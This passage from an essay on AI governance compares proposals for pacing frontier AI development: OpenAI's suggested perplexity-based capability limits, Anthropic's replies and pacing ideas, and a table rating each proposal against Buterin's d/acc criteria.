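On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied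 four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also proposed ways to pace AI development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Agreed limits would deal with one of Buterin's main fears, since no member could pull far ahead of the others. But they wouldn't bind a laboratory that hadn't signed. If the members stopped at a limit, a rival three months behind could reach it in about three months and carry on, so the agreement would soon have to become something like Plan A.

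The table applies Buterin's three criteria for a d/acc technology to the proposals.

| Proposal | Favours defence | Avoids central power | Moves technology forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Only if the leader's AI is aligned | No | Yes, until the pause |
| Early access for chosen defenders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreed capability limits | Yes, if everyone signs | Partly | No |
| Split model weights | Yes, if nobody keeps a copy | Mostly | Slowly |
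| Open-weight models | In software, after a delay | Yes | Yes |

Defence without decentralisation is therefore not d/acc as Buterin defines it, although it can still count as hardening and differential technological development. The label matters less for a finished repair than for the model that found it, because once a patch for a free web browser is public, users don't depend on Anthropic to keep it working. A company that published all the repairs from such a programme and let an independent body choose the participants would meet most of Buterin's second criterion without releasing the model.
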